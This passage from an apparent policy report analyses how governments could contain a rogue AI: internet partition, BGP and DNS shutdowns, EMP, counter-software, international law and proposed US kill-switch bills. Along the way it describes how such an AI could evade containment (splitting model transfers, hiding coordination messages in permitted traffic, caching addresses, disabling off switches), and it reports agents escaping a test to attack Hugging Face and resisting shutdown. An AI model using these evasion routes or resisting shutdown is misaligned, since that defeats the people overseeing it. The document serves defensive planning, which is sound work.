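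The model linked 225 countries through 354 submarine connections and 325 land borders. The researchers had to remove 72% to 92% of the submarine connections at random, depending on the year, before more than 10% of the nodes lost contact with the main group. Even when they removed 98%, only about 46% of the nodes were cut off, because the land links remained. Opderbeck expects that losing all submarine cables would leave, at best, separate local and national networks. That may be too pessimistic about Europe, Asia and Africa, where land links could still join many countries.

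Removing the most central connections first was far more effective, and 20% was enough to pass the threshold. Targeting the companies that host the nodes required removing only 5% of routing capacity, starting with five companies that included Amazon and the German host Hetzner. This suggests responders should ask the largest hosting companies to act before trying to cut cables.

Real cable faults support the general finding, since 87% of the faults that the researchers matched with Bitcoin data changed the number of reachable nodes by less than 5%. The West African cuts temporarily removed about 44% of the nodes in the affected region, which had only five to seven. Bitcoin is an imperfect substitute for a rogue AI because its nodes run on ordinary computers and exchange fairly little data, while a large model needs scarce chips and far more network capacity to copy itself.

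### How satellites get around the cables

Satellites carry less than 1% of the data between continents. TeleGeography estimates that sending a unit of data by cable costs about 1/2,800 as much as sending it by satellite. But satellite links would matter in a partition because they would keep working even if every cable landing station were closed.

The largest satellite network, Starlink, belongs to the American company SpaceX and consists of thousands of satellites in orbits roughly 500 kilometres high. A customer's terminal, a small antenna with a view of the sky, sends data to a passing satellite. The satellite sends it down to a *ground station*, which is connected by fibre to the rest of the internet.

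In the simplest arrangement, one satellite has to be in view of both the terminal and the ground station, so a government could end service in a region by closing the ground stations there and in nearby countries. But many Starlink satellites can pass data to one another by laser. Data from a terminal in Iran can reach a ground station in another country this way, so Iran can't stop the service by closing a ground station on its own territory.

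SpaceX can stop service over a territory much more easily, because its network must locate a terminal to serve it. In October 2025, the company said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. It could probably also shut down the whole network within minutes. In July 2025, a failure in its central software interrupted service worldwide for about two and a half hours.

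The government on the ground can do much less, as Iran's shutdowns show. Iran has banned Starlink, but people smuggled in terminals, and SpaceX made service available there during the shutdown of June 2025. A board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, had already backed Iran's complaint about unlicensed service, but the board had no way to switch the terminals off.

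In January 2026, Starlink users in Iran reported heavy data losses, apparently because the authorities were jamming the radio signals. The disruption varied by area, and although the authorities also searched for terminals and seized some, others kept working. Jamming has a limited range, so a government would have to know roughly where a terminal was or jam very large areas. Against a rogue AI, asking SpaceX to disable terminals would be quicker and more complete, as long as SpaceX agreed or the US government could compel it.

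Other satellite networks would remain, and SpaceX can't switch them off. The European company Eutelsat operates OneWeb, and China is building several large networks.

### How long a model takes to copy

A partition that leaves some slow links open can still considerably delay the copying of a large model. A 1 TB model contains 8 trillion bits, which take about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. At 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a satellite terminal, sending the same model takes about 4.6 days.

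The table compares this model with the nine-billion-parameter model compressed to 4.5 GB and with a text message of about 1,000 words (roughly 6 kilobytes). The last row uses the speed of an older satellite phone, 2.4 kilobits per second (kbit/s).

| Link | 1 TB model | 4.5 GB model | 1,000-word message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre connection, 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 4 seconds | Under a millisecond |
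| Fast home fibre, 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 36 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| Satellite terminal, 20 Mbit/s | 4.6 days | 30 minutes | 2.4 milliseconds |
| Older satellite phone, 2.4 kbit/s | 106 years | 174 days | 20 seconds |

These are minimum times because they leave out interruptions, competing traffic and signal delay. A transfer over a congested satellite link could take much longer, and engineers might notice several days of continuous uploading.

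An AI with access to several links could divide the file between them. A hundred satellite terminals, each sending at 20 Mbit/s, could together move the 1 TB model in a little over an hour. A person could also carry a copy on a drive, and an eight-hour flight would deliver it more than four days sooner than a single satellite terminal could.

Slow links do much less to stop copies from coordinating, since even a satellite phone could send a password or the time for a joint attack within seconds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board without moving any model weights. Short messages would also be hard to block, because an AI could hide them in email or other traffic that responders had chosen to let through.

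If the only remaining link dropped from 10 Gbit/s to 20 Mbit/s, copying a large model across it would take 500 times as long. That might give responders days to prepare machines on the other side, but it wouldn't slow copying between machines on the same side.

### Whose consent a partition needs

Each kind of link has different owners and regulators.

| Link | Usual owner | Who licenses it | Who can close it |
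|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine cable | A group of telecoms companies, or one company such as Google | Each country where it lands | The operator or government at either end |
| Internet exchange | A company or an association of networks | The host country, often under general business or telecoms law | The exchange's operator or the host government |
| Private land link | Telecoms, cloud and other large companies | The countries it crosses, where they require a licence | The owner, or the government at either end |
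| Satellite network | A company or a state | The operator's home country for the satellites, and each country served for terminals and ground stations | The operator or its home government |

Ownership of submarine cables can be complicated. The Indian company Tata Communications runs one of the cables damaged in the Red Sea, and a consortium runs another under the oversight of Alcatel Submarine Networks, a French company, according to Fortune's *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (2025). In the United States, a new cable needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission, and a group of agencies known as Team Telecom reviews foreign participation.

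A cable needs working equipment at both ends, so the government at either end can stop traffic by having its landing station switched off. This is easier to reverse than cutting the cable. TeleGeography reports that a repair ship takes about a month and a half on average to start work after a fault, often because of permit delays. Cutting all 607 cable systems once would cause about as many faults as normally occur in three years, and the worldwide fleet has 62 installation and repair ships.

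A link can be closed from either end, so a partition doesn't need every government's consent. But a link stays open if the governments and operators at both ends refuse to close it. To separate North America from Europe, for example, the United States and Canada could switch off every transatlantic cable that lands on their shores, but data could still travel through Latin America and across the South Atlantic. They would need Latin American countries to close those routes, or they would have to cut themselves off from Latin America too. They would also have to close their own cables across the Pacific, since data could reach Europe through Asia.

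The United States has unusual influence over these routes. TeleGeography estimates that nearly 80% of communication between continents passes through or ends in the country, down from 97% in 2005. American companies also own many of the largest private networks. The US government could therefore cause enormous disruption alone, but other countries could reroute some of the affected traffic around American territory.

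Rivalry between major powers may make some of these divisions easier. *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?* (2026) describes efforts to reroute cables and exclude suppliers to create "trusted corridors". If the United States and China end up with fewer links between their networks, responders would have fewer to close. Third countries connected to both could still carry data between them.

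Isolating a country against its government's wishes would be the hardest case. If a rogue AI were spreading in China and the Chinese government refused to disconnect, China's 14 land neighbours and every place its submarine cables reach would have to close their links to it. The operators of any satellites serving the country, including Chinese operators, would have to do the same. The isolation would fail if Russia kept even one fast link open.

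## RAND's study of three worldwide measures

Partitioning the internet would require many governments and companies to act together, and they might not have time to agree. In his RAND paper, Vermeer therefore looked for measures that the United States could take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. He examined three: shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and releasing software to fight the AI. He expects none of them to work reliably.

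The RAND study covers only the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world or is about to, and the US government has concluded that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the government's own survival. Such an AI might have access to important computer and physical systems, keep running without human maintenance, and have goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale, but no known AI fits this description.

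### Withdrawing the largest networks' routes

Besides disconnecting cables and exchanges, Vermeer considered shutting down the internet through BGP and DNS. The BGP measure would be roughly a worldwide version of Egypt's 2011 shutdown. It would start with the *Tier 1 networks*, the largest carriers, which can reach the whole internet without paying another network. They include Lumen in the United States, Arelion in Sweden and Tata Communications in India.

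They would have to act almost simultaneously, because if Lumen alone withdrew its routes, much of its traffic would move to other carriers. A router that loses a route switches to another one it has stored, and it passes on the withdrawal only if it has none, according to *BGP in 2025* by Geoff Huston, a researcher at the Asia-Pacific address registry (Huston, 2026).

Vermeer thinks that if every Tier 1 network withdrew all its routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. This may overstate the effect, because two networks with a direct link don't need a Tier 1 network to reach each other, and the big cloud and content companies have many such links. An AI in one of their data centres might lose contact with most of the world but still reach the networks directly linked to that company's.

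The Tier 1 networks could make the outage last longer by ignoring route withdrawals from their neighbours, as a large carrier did by accident in 2020. If a bank switches from a failing carrier to another, but the failing carrier keeps announcing that it can reach the bank, some of the bank's incoming data will still go to the failing carrier and be lost.

For the BGP measure to work, the US government would have to gain control of nearly all the Tier 1 networks at the same time. Vermeer expects most of them to be outside the country, and there is no official list. If the government controlled only the American ones, it might be able to isolate the United States from the rest of the world, but it could not shut down the internet elsewhere.

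The networks would also have to quickly stop routing traffic, but their policies differ, and monitoring systems would detect such a large change and might automatically reverse it. Finally, the shutdown would work only if the AI could not build fast routes through smaller networks. Vermeer doubts this assumption most, because a very capable AI could set up new routes through systems it controlled.

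He adds that a complete shutdown would require all of the internet's roughly 200,000 networks to withdraw their routes. That number is about two and a half times too high. Huston counted about 77,900 networks in the main routing table in January 2026, and The ISP Column (2025), the series in which he publishes, counted 83,739 on 8 May 2025. Only about 11,400 of the networks in the January count carried traffic for others. Even at the lower count, the task is far too large for one government in an emergency.

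Another approach would rely on the certificates that networks use to check one another's announcements. Five regional registries manage these certificates. Under BGPSec, a more secure version of BGP, someone who controlled the registries' keys could revoke the Tier 1 networks' certificates, and other networks would then reject their routes. But BGPSec is rare. Vermeer cites a 2022 survey in which only 15% of the network operators surveyed had even reviewed or tested it.

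A simpler and much more common check uses the same certificates to confirm that the right network is announcing a block of addresses. At the end of 2025, it covered about 1.8 billion addresses, up 10% in a year, according to a post on the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators. That is almost 60% of the 3.1 billion addresses Huston found in the routing table. Revoking these certificates would do little by itself, because networks usually accept a route that has no certificate. Someone would instead have to issue false certificates that named the wrong networks. Also, four of the five registries are outside the United States, in the Netherlands, Australia, Uruguay and Mauritius.

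### Switching off the domain name system

Vermeer considers DNS an easier target because fewer organisations control it. When someone visits example.org, a server called a *resolver*, usually at their internet provider, looks up the name. If it has no stored answer, it queries a *root server* to find which servers handle names ending in .org, and then works its way down to example.org. The world has 13 root servers, each made up of many machines that share an address, with nearly 2,000 machines in total. Twelve organisations operate them, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

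The US government could try to shut down all 13 root servers or make them give false answers. Controlling the nine American operators wouldn't be enough, because every root server holds the same list and a resolver that gets no answer from one tries another. The three foreign operators could keep DNS working for most of the world if their machines could handle the extra queries.

Other governments could also replace the missing servers. The root list is public and only a few megabytes in size, so a network can redirect queries meant for a root server to its own machine and answer them from a copy. Russia's sovereign internet law already provides for a national version of DNS. A worldwide shutdown would therefore require the three foreign operators to cooperate and other governments not to set up substitutes.

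Even a complete shutdown of the root servers would take time to have an effect, because resolvers keep the answers they receive. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after a day, but two days is a better estimate for many of them. Resolvers may keep the records that point to the .org or .com servers for 48 hours, according to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates DNS (ICANN, 2015). Duane Wessels of Verisign, which runs two of the root servers, wrote in *Different TTLs in the root zone* (Wessels, 2015) that this period had not changed as far back as his group could see.

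A resolver that fetched the .org record an hour before the shutdown could use it for another 47 hours. If resolvers had fetched their copies at evenly spread times, half the copies would still be valid after one day and none after two. However, some resolvers discard records early. Resolvers that check cryptographic signatures also rely on a record that lasts only 24 hours, so Vermeer's estimate may be about right for them.

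Some administrators keep a copy of the whole root list. By default, such a copy expires after a week without an update, based on a setting quoted in a NANOG post from May 2026. According to the post, many DNS providers use systems that ignore the setting. Names could therefore keep working in some places for at least several days after the root servers stopped.

A government that wanted a faster off switch could ask for shorter storage times. ICANN found that cutting them to one day would not significantly increase traffic to the root servers. But longer times help the internet survive accidental failures, which are much more likely than a rogue AI.

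The bigger problem is that an AI may not need domain names. The AI could save the numerical addresses of the machines it used while DNS still worked. A list of 1,000 addresses takes up about four kilobytes. Some addresses would change, but copies of the AI could send one another the new ones. Most people and companies couldn't work this way, and their email, payments and software updates would start to fail. The DNS measure could therefore do more harm to the people fighting the AI than to the AI.

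The BGP measure would work better against an AI that splits its model between machines in different places. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes such an AI. Each machine does part of the calculation and sends the result to the next. A complete copy of a model on one server would keep running if it lost contact with other machines, but a split model could not run until its machines reconnected or one site assembled all the parts.

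Neither measure removes the AI. Vermeer points out that people would still have to eradicate it, and that after a successful BGP shutdown they would have to coordinate that work without the internet.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the ground releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field deflects these electrons, and their sudden motion produces an *electromagnetic pulse* (EMP). The fastest part of the pulse creates voltages in wires and other conductors that can damage connected electronics. A slower part can damage long power lines and attached equipment.

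The usual benchmark for the peak field is 50,000 volts per metre (V/m). A conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts:

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

This could permanently damage small electronic components. Longer wires pick up more energy. Above a certain size, a more powerful bomb doesn't produce a much stronger peak field, so a bigger one alone can't overcome good shielding.

A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside tenfold, to 5,000 V/m. The same conductor would then pick up 50 volts. Masonry and concrete also weaken the field, though by less. Many modern devices have some protection against static electricity, which may also help against the pulse. Vermeer thinks the construction of large data centres may shield them especially well. Home devices and hospital equipment in ordinary buildings could suffer more damage than the AI's servers.

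Nobody can reliably predict how much equipment would fail. In the 1962 Starfish Prime test, the United States exploded a 1.45-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*. But the electronics of 1962 are a poor guide to how a modern data centre would fare, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting off another pulse.

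Height also involves a trade-off. A higher explosion affects a larger area but produces a weaker peak field. To reach the highest field strengths on the ground, the explosion generally has to be less than 100 kilometres up. The pulse would then affect more than a million square kilometres, but its strength would exceed 75% of the peak over only about 100,000 of them. Using these figures, Vermeer calculated how many explosions it would take to cover a tenth of the world's land:

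10% × 150 million km² = 15 million km²

15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² per detonation = 150 detonations

He calls this an extreme notional example. The tenth is an assumption, not an estimate of how much land contains the AI's machines. Covering all land in the same way would take 1,500 detonations, and he estimates 50 to 100 for the contiguous United States alone. The atmosphere would also need an unknown amount of time to recover between explosions, during which surviving copies of the AI could spread.

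A government could use fewer explosions if it aimed only at data centres, but it couldn't confine the damage to them. A circle of 100,000 square kilometres has a radius of about 180 kilometres. If it were centred on the data centres of northern Virginia, it would include Washington, Baltimore and Richmond, and the weaker field would reach much further.

Such an attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back, which would be hard to know beforehand. The AI might restore itself from a stored copy in a shielded building while the surrounding region had no electricity. If responders knew where the AI's machines were, they could cut power to those sites with far less damage.

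The greatest danger is nuclear war. If the United States launched missiles towards Russia or China, those countries' warning systems could detect the launch but not the reason for it. Their leaders would have minutes to judge whether the warheads would explode in space or over their cities. Even if they believed an American explanation, the explosions would cripple their infrastructure. Vermeer writes that without communication between several states and a credible signal of intent, the launch would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

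The need to communicate conflicts with the other measures. If the United States had already shut down the internet, it would have fewer ways to explain the launch. Other governments might also suspect that the AI had forged the explanation. They could agree beforehand to explosions over their territory, but then the United States would no longer be acting alone.

Later work suggests that allies would also object. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* describes a workshop in which participants ranked responses to an imagined attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to nuclear EMP, which they considered highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO, even as a form of "information warfare". People might judge differently in Vermeer's scenario, because a threat to humanity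 is much more serious than a drone attack. But the workshop gives little reason to expect other states to quickly accept a nuclear explosion as a defensive measure.

### Software that fights the AI

Vermeer considers two kinds of software, both more targeted than a shutdown or a nuclear explosion. The first, *digital vermin*, is an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist for programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing resources the rogue AI needs. The second is a *hunter/killer AI*, which would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them.

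Digital vermin could work by filling the memory a rogue AI needs. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model leaves 128 GB free on a server with eight 141 GB chips, so it would not fit if the vermin had already taken 200 GB. The AI could respond by compressing its weights to 500 GB, and the vermin would then have to take more memory. The server's owner, perhaps a hospital or a laboratory working on the emergency, would lose the same memory.

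Both kinds of software would have to break into machines and keep running there. Vermeer assumes that governments could do this, since a rogue AI that warranted such a response presumably could already. But he adds that the AI might fix the weaknesses it had used to get in, which would keep the counter-software out.

The software would also have to adapt faster than the AI could defend itself, which makes it harder to control. Suppose a hunter/killer AI needs a person's approval for each deletion. If each decision takes ten minutes, one person can approve 144 deletions in 24 hours. A large team could approve more, but a rogue AI could still spread faster than the team could approve deletions. Letting the hunter delete without approval would remove the delay, but if it misidentified an ordinary program as part of the rogue AI, it could delete that program on thousands of machines before anyone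 noticed.

An off switch would make the counter-software safer, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Vermeer treats the switch as optional for digital vermin because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards. For hunter/killer AI, he requires human control or reliable alignment with human aims, but suspects this may be incompatible with the ability to defeat the rogue AI. Other AI systems could watch the hunter, though the restrictions they impose might weaken it too much.

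The hunter would have an important advantage in computing power, because governments and companies could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal capacity from scattered machines. If more computing power makes an AI more capable, the hunter might win despite its restrictions. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with the paper's conclusions but was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check.

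The Welchia worm, a much simpler program, shows how such software can cause harm even when it removes its target. In August 2003, it entered Windows computers through a weakness that another worm, Blaster, was using. It deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. But its search for more computers created enough traffic to disrupt networks, including the one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. A rogue AI might also change its behaviour to resist removal, which Blaster couldn't do.

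Dubber and Lazar suggest defensive tools that avoid some of these problems. Defenders could set up *honeypots*, decoy machines that lure an AI into leaving parts of its model where researchers can study them. They could also feed the AI corrupted data or instructions to make it erratic, and use other AI tools to spot unusual copying across networks. A honeypot can stay on machines whose owners have agreed to host it, so it doesn't have to break into other machines or spread by itself. But it can catch only the copies that reach it, and Dubber and Lazar warn that defenders couldn't be sure they had finished until they had found every fragment.

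Vermeer also considers combining the measures. Counter-software would attack the AI first, an internet shutdown would then limit its spread, and EMP would remain a last resort. The shutdown would be difficult to time, because an early one would stop the counter-software from reaching new machines and a late one would give the AI more time to copy itself.

### What Vermeer concludes, and how far it holds

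Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, though he gives counter-software better odds than the other measures. He also concludes that planning and coordination before a crisis could reduce the risk, because a state that acts alone at short notice will probably fail. Since nobody has a good way to stop such an AI, he considers preventing one from emerging to be of the highest importance.

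There is a strong case against acting alone because each measure depends on several doubtful assumptions, and most would harm other countries or need their help. The paper offers weaker support for coordination, since it doesn't test any coordinated measure. Vermeer suggests that advance agreements might allow faster local and national responses, but he doesn't show that those responses would stop the same AI.

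He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or separating networks, because they don't have worldwide reach, but he considers them likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. Companies are already developing some of these measures. Salesforce's MuleSoft unit offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one agent or an entire company's account and block the credentials an agent needs, according to Axios. This could contain an agent that still depends on those credentials, but not one with its own weights on someone else's server.

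Local measures also depend on noticing the problem. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to challenge it. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight. A company with a working off switch might therefore not realise that it needed to use it.

The findings depend heavily on the assumption of an extreme opponent. A less capable agent might rely on ordinary software that needs DNS, and might be unable to build new routes when BGP failed. An internet shutdown would work better against such an agent, but the threat would be much less likely to justify the shutdown's harm. Vermeer's pessimism therefore applies more to an AI near the upper end of what people fear than to one that responders could still remove with milder measures.

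The events of 2026 don't show which kind of AI governments should expect. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that recent agents did what their developers had trained them to do in badly secured test environments (Gulf News, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, 2026). In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, describes how an AI could rent computing power from a cloud company and run there without its developer's knowledge. It could then spread by breaking into other machines or finding money to rent them. At first it would need only an account and a way to pay, so the cloud company could stop it if someone noticed in time.

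Vermeer thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, but that loss of control is likely enough to prepare for. He told Vox that against a malevolent AI spread around the world, "we have only bad options left to us". According to Vox, all three measures require people to keep control of their government and military systems, and an AI could study the options and prepare for them.

### Acting on other states' territory

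A state that deleted an AI from a foreign server or damaged foreign electronics without permission could violate international law. It might defend itself with a *plea of necessity*, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act in an emergency. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the affected states or of the international community as a whole. The state also can't use the plea if it contributed to the emergency.

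The Commission cites the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off England in 1967, as an example. After other efforts had failed, the British government bombed the ship outside British territorial waters to burn the oil threatening the coast. No state protested. By contrast, in 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea over its withdrawal from a dam project on the Danube. The court found that the environmental danger wasn't certain or imminent enough, and that Hungary had other ways to deal with it.

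The plea doesn't require the other state to have done anything wrong, which matters if a rogue AI is using a company's server without the host government's knowledge. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, says a state may be able to use the plea even when it can't identify who is behind a threat.

Suppose a rogue AI on a server in Finland is attacking hospitals in the United States. If Finnish authorities can switch off the server in time, American hacking isn't the only way to stop the attack, and the plea of necessity fails. If nobody in Finland can act before patients die, the United States has a better case for deleting that one copy, but a much weaker case for releasing digital vermin that would slow hospitals and banks across Europe.

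An EMP would almost certainly fail the test because it would seriously harm the countries beneath it. It would probably also count as a use of force, and necessity can't excuse aggression. Shutting down the internet worldwide would be hard to defend too, since every connected country has an essential interest in keeping some of its services running. Giving orders to American operators would be legally simpler for the United States than breaking into foreign operators' systems, although the effects abroad could still cause a dispute.

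An imminent danger is also hardest to prove early on, when action would help most. A single copy may be easy to remove while it is only preparing to spread, but a government would have to explain why it couldn't wait for permission. A few hours later, the danger might be obvious, but there might be too many copies to remove.

The rule about contributing to the emergency creates a particular problem for the United States and China, whose companies build many of the most capable AI systems. The Commission says that a state loses the plea only if its contribution was substantial. If an American company had released the AI by accident, other governments might argue that weak American regulation was a substantial contribution. No court has decided such a case. Even a successful plea wouldn't necessarily free the United States from paying compensation for the damage.

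## Who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence

If the AI runs on machines that belong to a company under a government's jurisdiction, the government can order the company to switch it off, provided the law allows it, and doesn't need to break into foreign servers. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law for this purpose, but the US government had used a different law to take two AI models out of service.

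### The June 2026 export controls

The Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls on 12 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Anthropic said this happened after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method let the researchers use the model to find security weaknesses in software and show how to exploit them.

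The controls applied only to foreign nationals. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored access to the models.

The US government can therefore, in effect, cut off a model's users worldwide without a shutdown law, as long as the developer complies. This case was technically easy because the worry was misuse of the models, not escaped copies. Export controls would have been far less useful in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test that had no customers to cut off. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" because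 it had nothing more suitable.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the sponsors wrote it before that disclosure.

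The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If an AI chip rented for $2.50 an hour, $100 million would pay for 40 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips for about 104 days. If the rent fell to $1.25, the same computing would cost $50 million and the bill might no longer cover the system.

The company would also have to offer the system to others, for example as an online service, and have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. The quoted phrase is ambiguous. If it refers to one particular model, a model released in September 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025, so the rules would not cover it in its first months, when its developer would know least about how it behaved in use. If it refers to all of a company's large models, the rules would cover the leading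 developers but not a new company with a powerful model and few customers.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days to update the definitions, which could close some of these gaps. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end or suspend users' access, and shut down the whole system. In writing the detailed rules, CISA would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The government would not get its own switch or direct access to the companies' servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out.

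### What counts as an incident

The government could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", which means that one of the following has happened:

- The AI has sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI has done something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this has killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
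- The AI has hidden a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI has pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario, and its examples include an AI that gains access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second of these requires any harm, so officials could act against an AI that had obtained its weights but hadn't yet used them. The last one is extremely broad, since a programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault has arguably pursued an unintended goal. In practice, the main limit would be the requirement that any order be proportionate to the incident.

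To issue an emergency order, the secretary of homeland security would have to determine that an incident "has occurred", so a warning that one was about to happen would not be enough. The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill only where it describes the milder measures that CISA would consider for its rules.

The bill also excludes incidents during *red-teaming* (simulated attacks to find a system's flaws) or "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the breach wasn't red-teaming, because the bill's definition requires a controlled environment and the agents had left it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its test still fell under that exclusion.

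Lieu's office says the bill addresses both this breach and the problem with Anthropic's models. That's doubtful for the Anthropic case too. A user who gets around a model's safeguards has misused it, but the model hasn't necessarily hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. Congress could fix the testing problem by ending the exclusion as soon as an AI reaches a system outside the test. To cover the Anthropic case, the bill would have to define a new kind of incident, based on what people could do with a model.

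### How the order would work

The secretary of homeland security would make the decision, acting through CISA's director. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement.

The bill sets no standard of proof. US courts generally expect an agency to explain its decision and have evidence that reasonably supports it, which is far less than a criminal conviction requires. A court might well accept an order based on incomplete records if the secretary explained why waiting was dangerous.

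The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", keep the weights and activity records, notify users where possible and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. Investigators would need the weights to find out what went wrong, but someone could also use them to restart the AI.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and it would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company got a decision. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

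Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would quickly ruin it. A company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could treat the fine as a business expense. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the emergency order, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

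### Copies that an order wouldn't reach

A shutdown order would work on copies the company controls, including those it runs in its own data centres abroad. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that clever models can resist being switched off by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch.

If a model has copied itself to a Finnish company's server, ordering the developer to shut the model down won't stop that copy. The Finnish company probably isn't covered, because it doesn't sell access to the model and may not know the model is there. The secretary could investigate abroad only "consistent with applicable law", which would usually mean asking Finland for help.

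Some machines inside the United States could also be beyond the bill's reach. A large cloud company that sells access to a covered model might qualify under the bill, but a hospital or university whose server an AI had taken over would not, and neither would the mid-sized firm in the scenario by Colgan and colleagues, which presumably earned far less than $500 million from its agent. Forcing such owners to disconnect would mean overcoming the legal and practical obstacles to cutting a building's power or network links.

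The developer of an open-weight model could shut down its own online service, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running the model. The AI that spreads may also be a different model from the one that started the attack. In tests by Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT models installed copies of Qwen. If that happened outside a laboratory, an order to Anthropic or OpenAI could stop the agent that began the break-ins but not the copies it left behind.

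### Other laws and proposals

A separate Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would force AI companies to build their own means of slowing or halting their agents, according to The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’*. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use them. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, arguing that an open-ended rule could reach search engines and medical software (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

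Two other bills would give the government broader powers. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it would allow action before an incident. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a federal department that could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet or disabled, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports.

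In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down fully. The requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A later California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 but gives the state no power to order a shutdown. It requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

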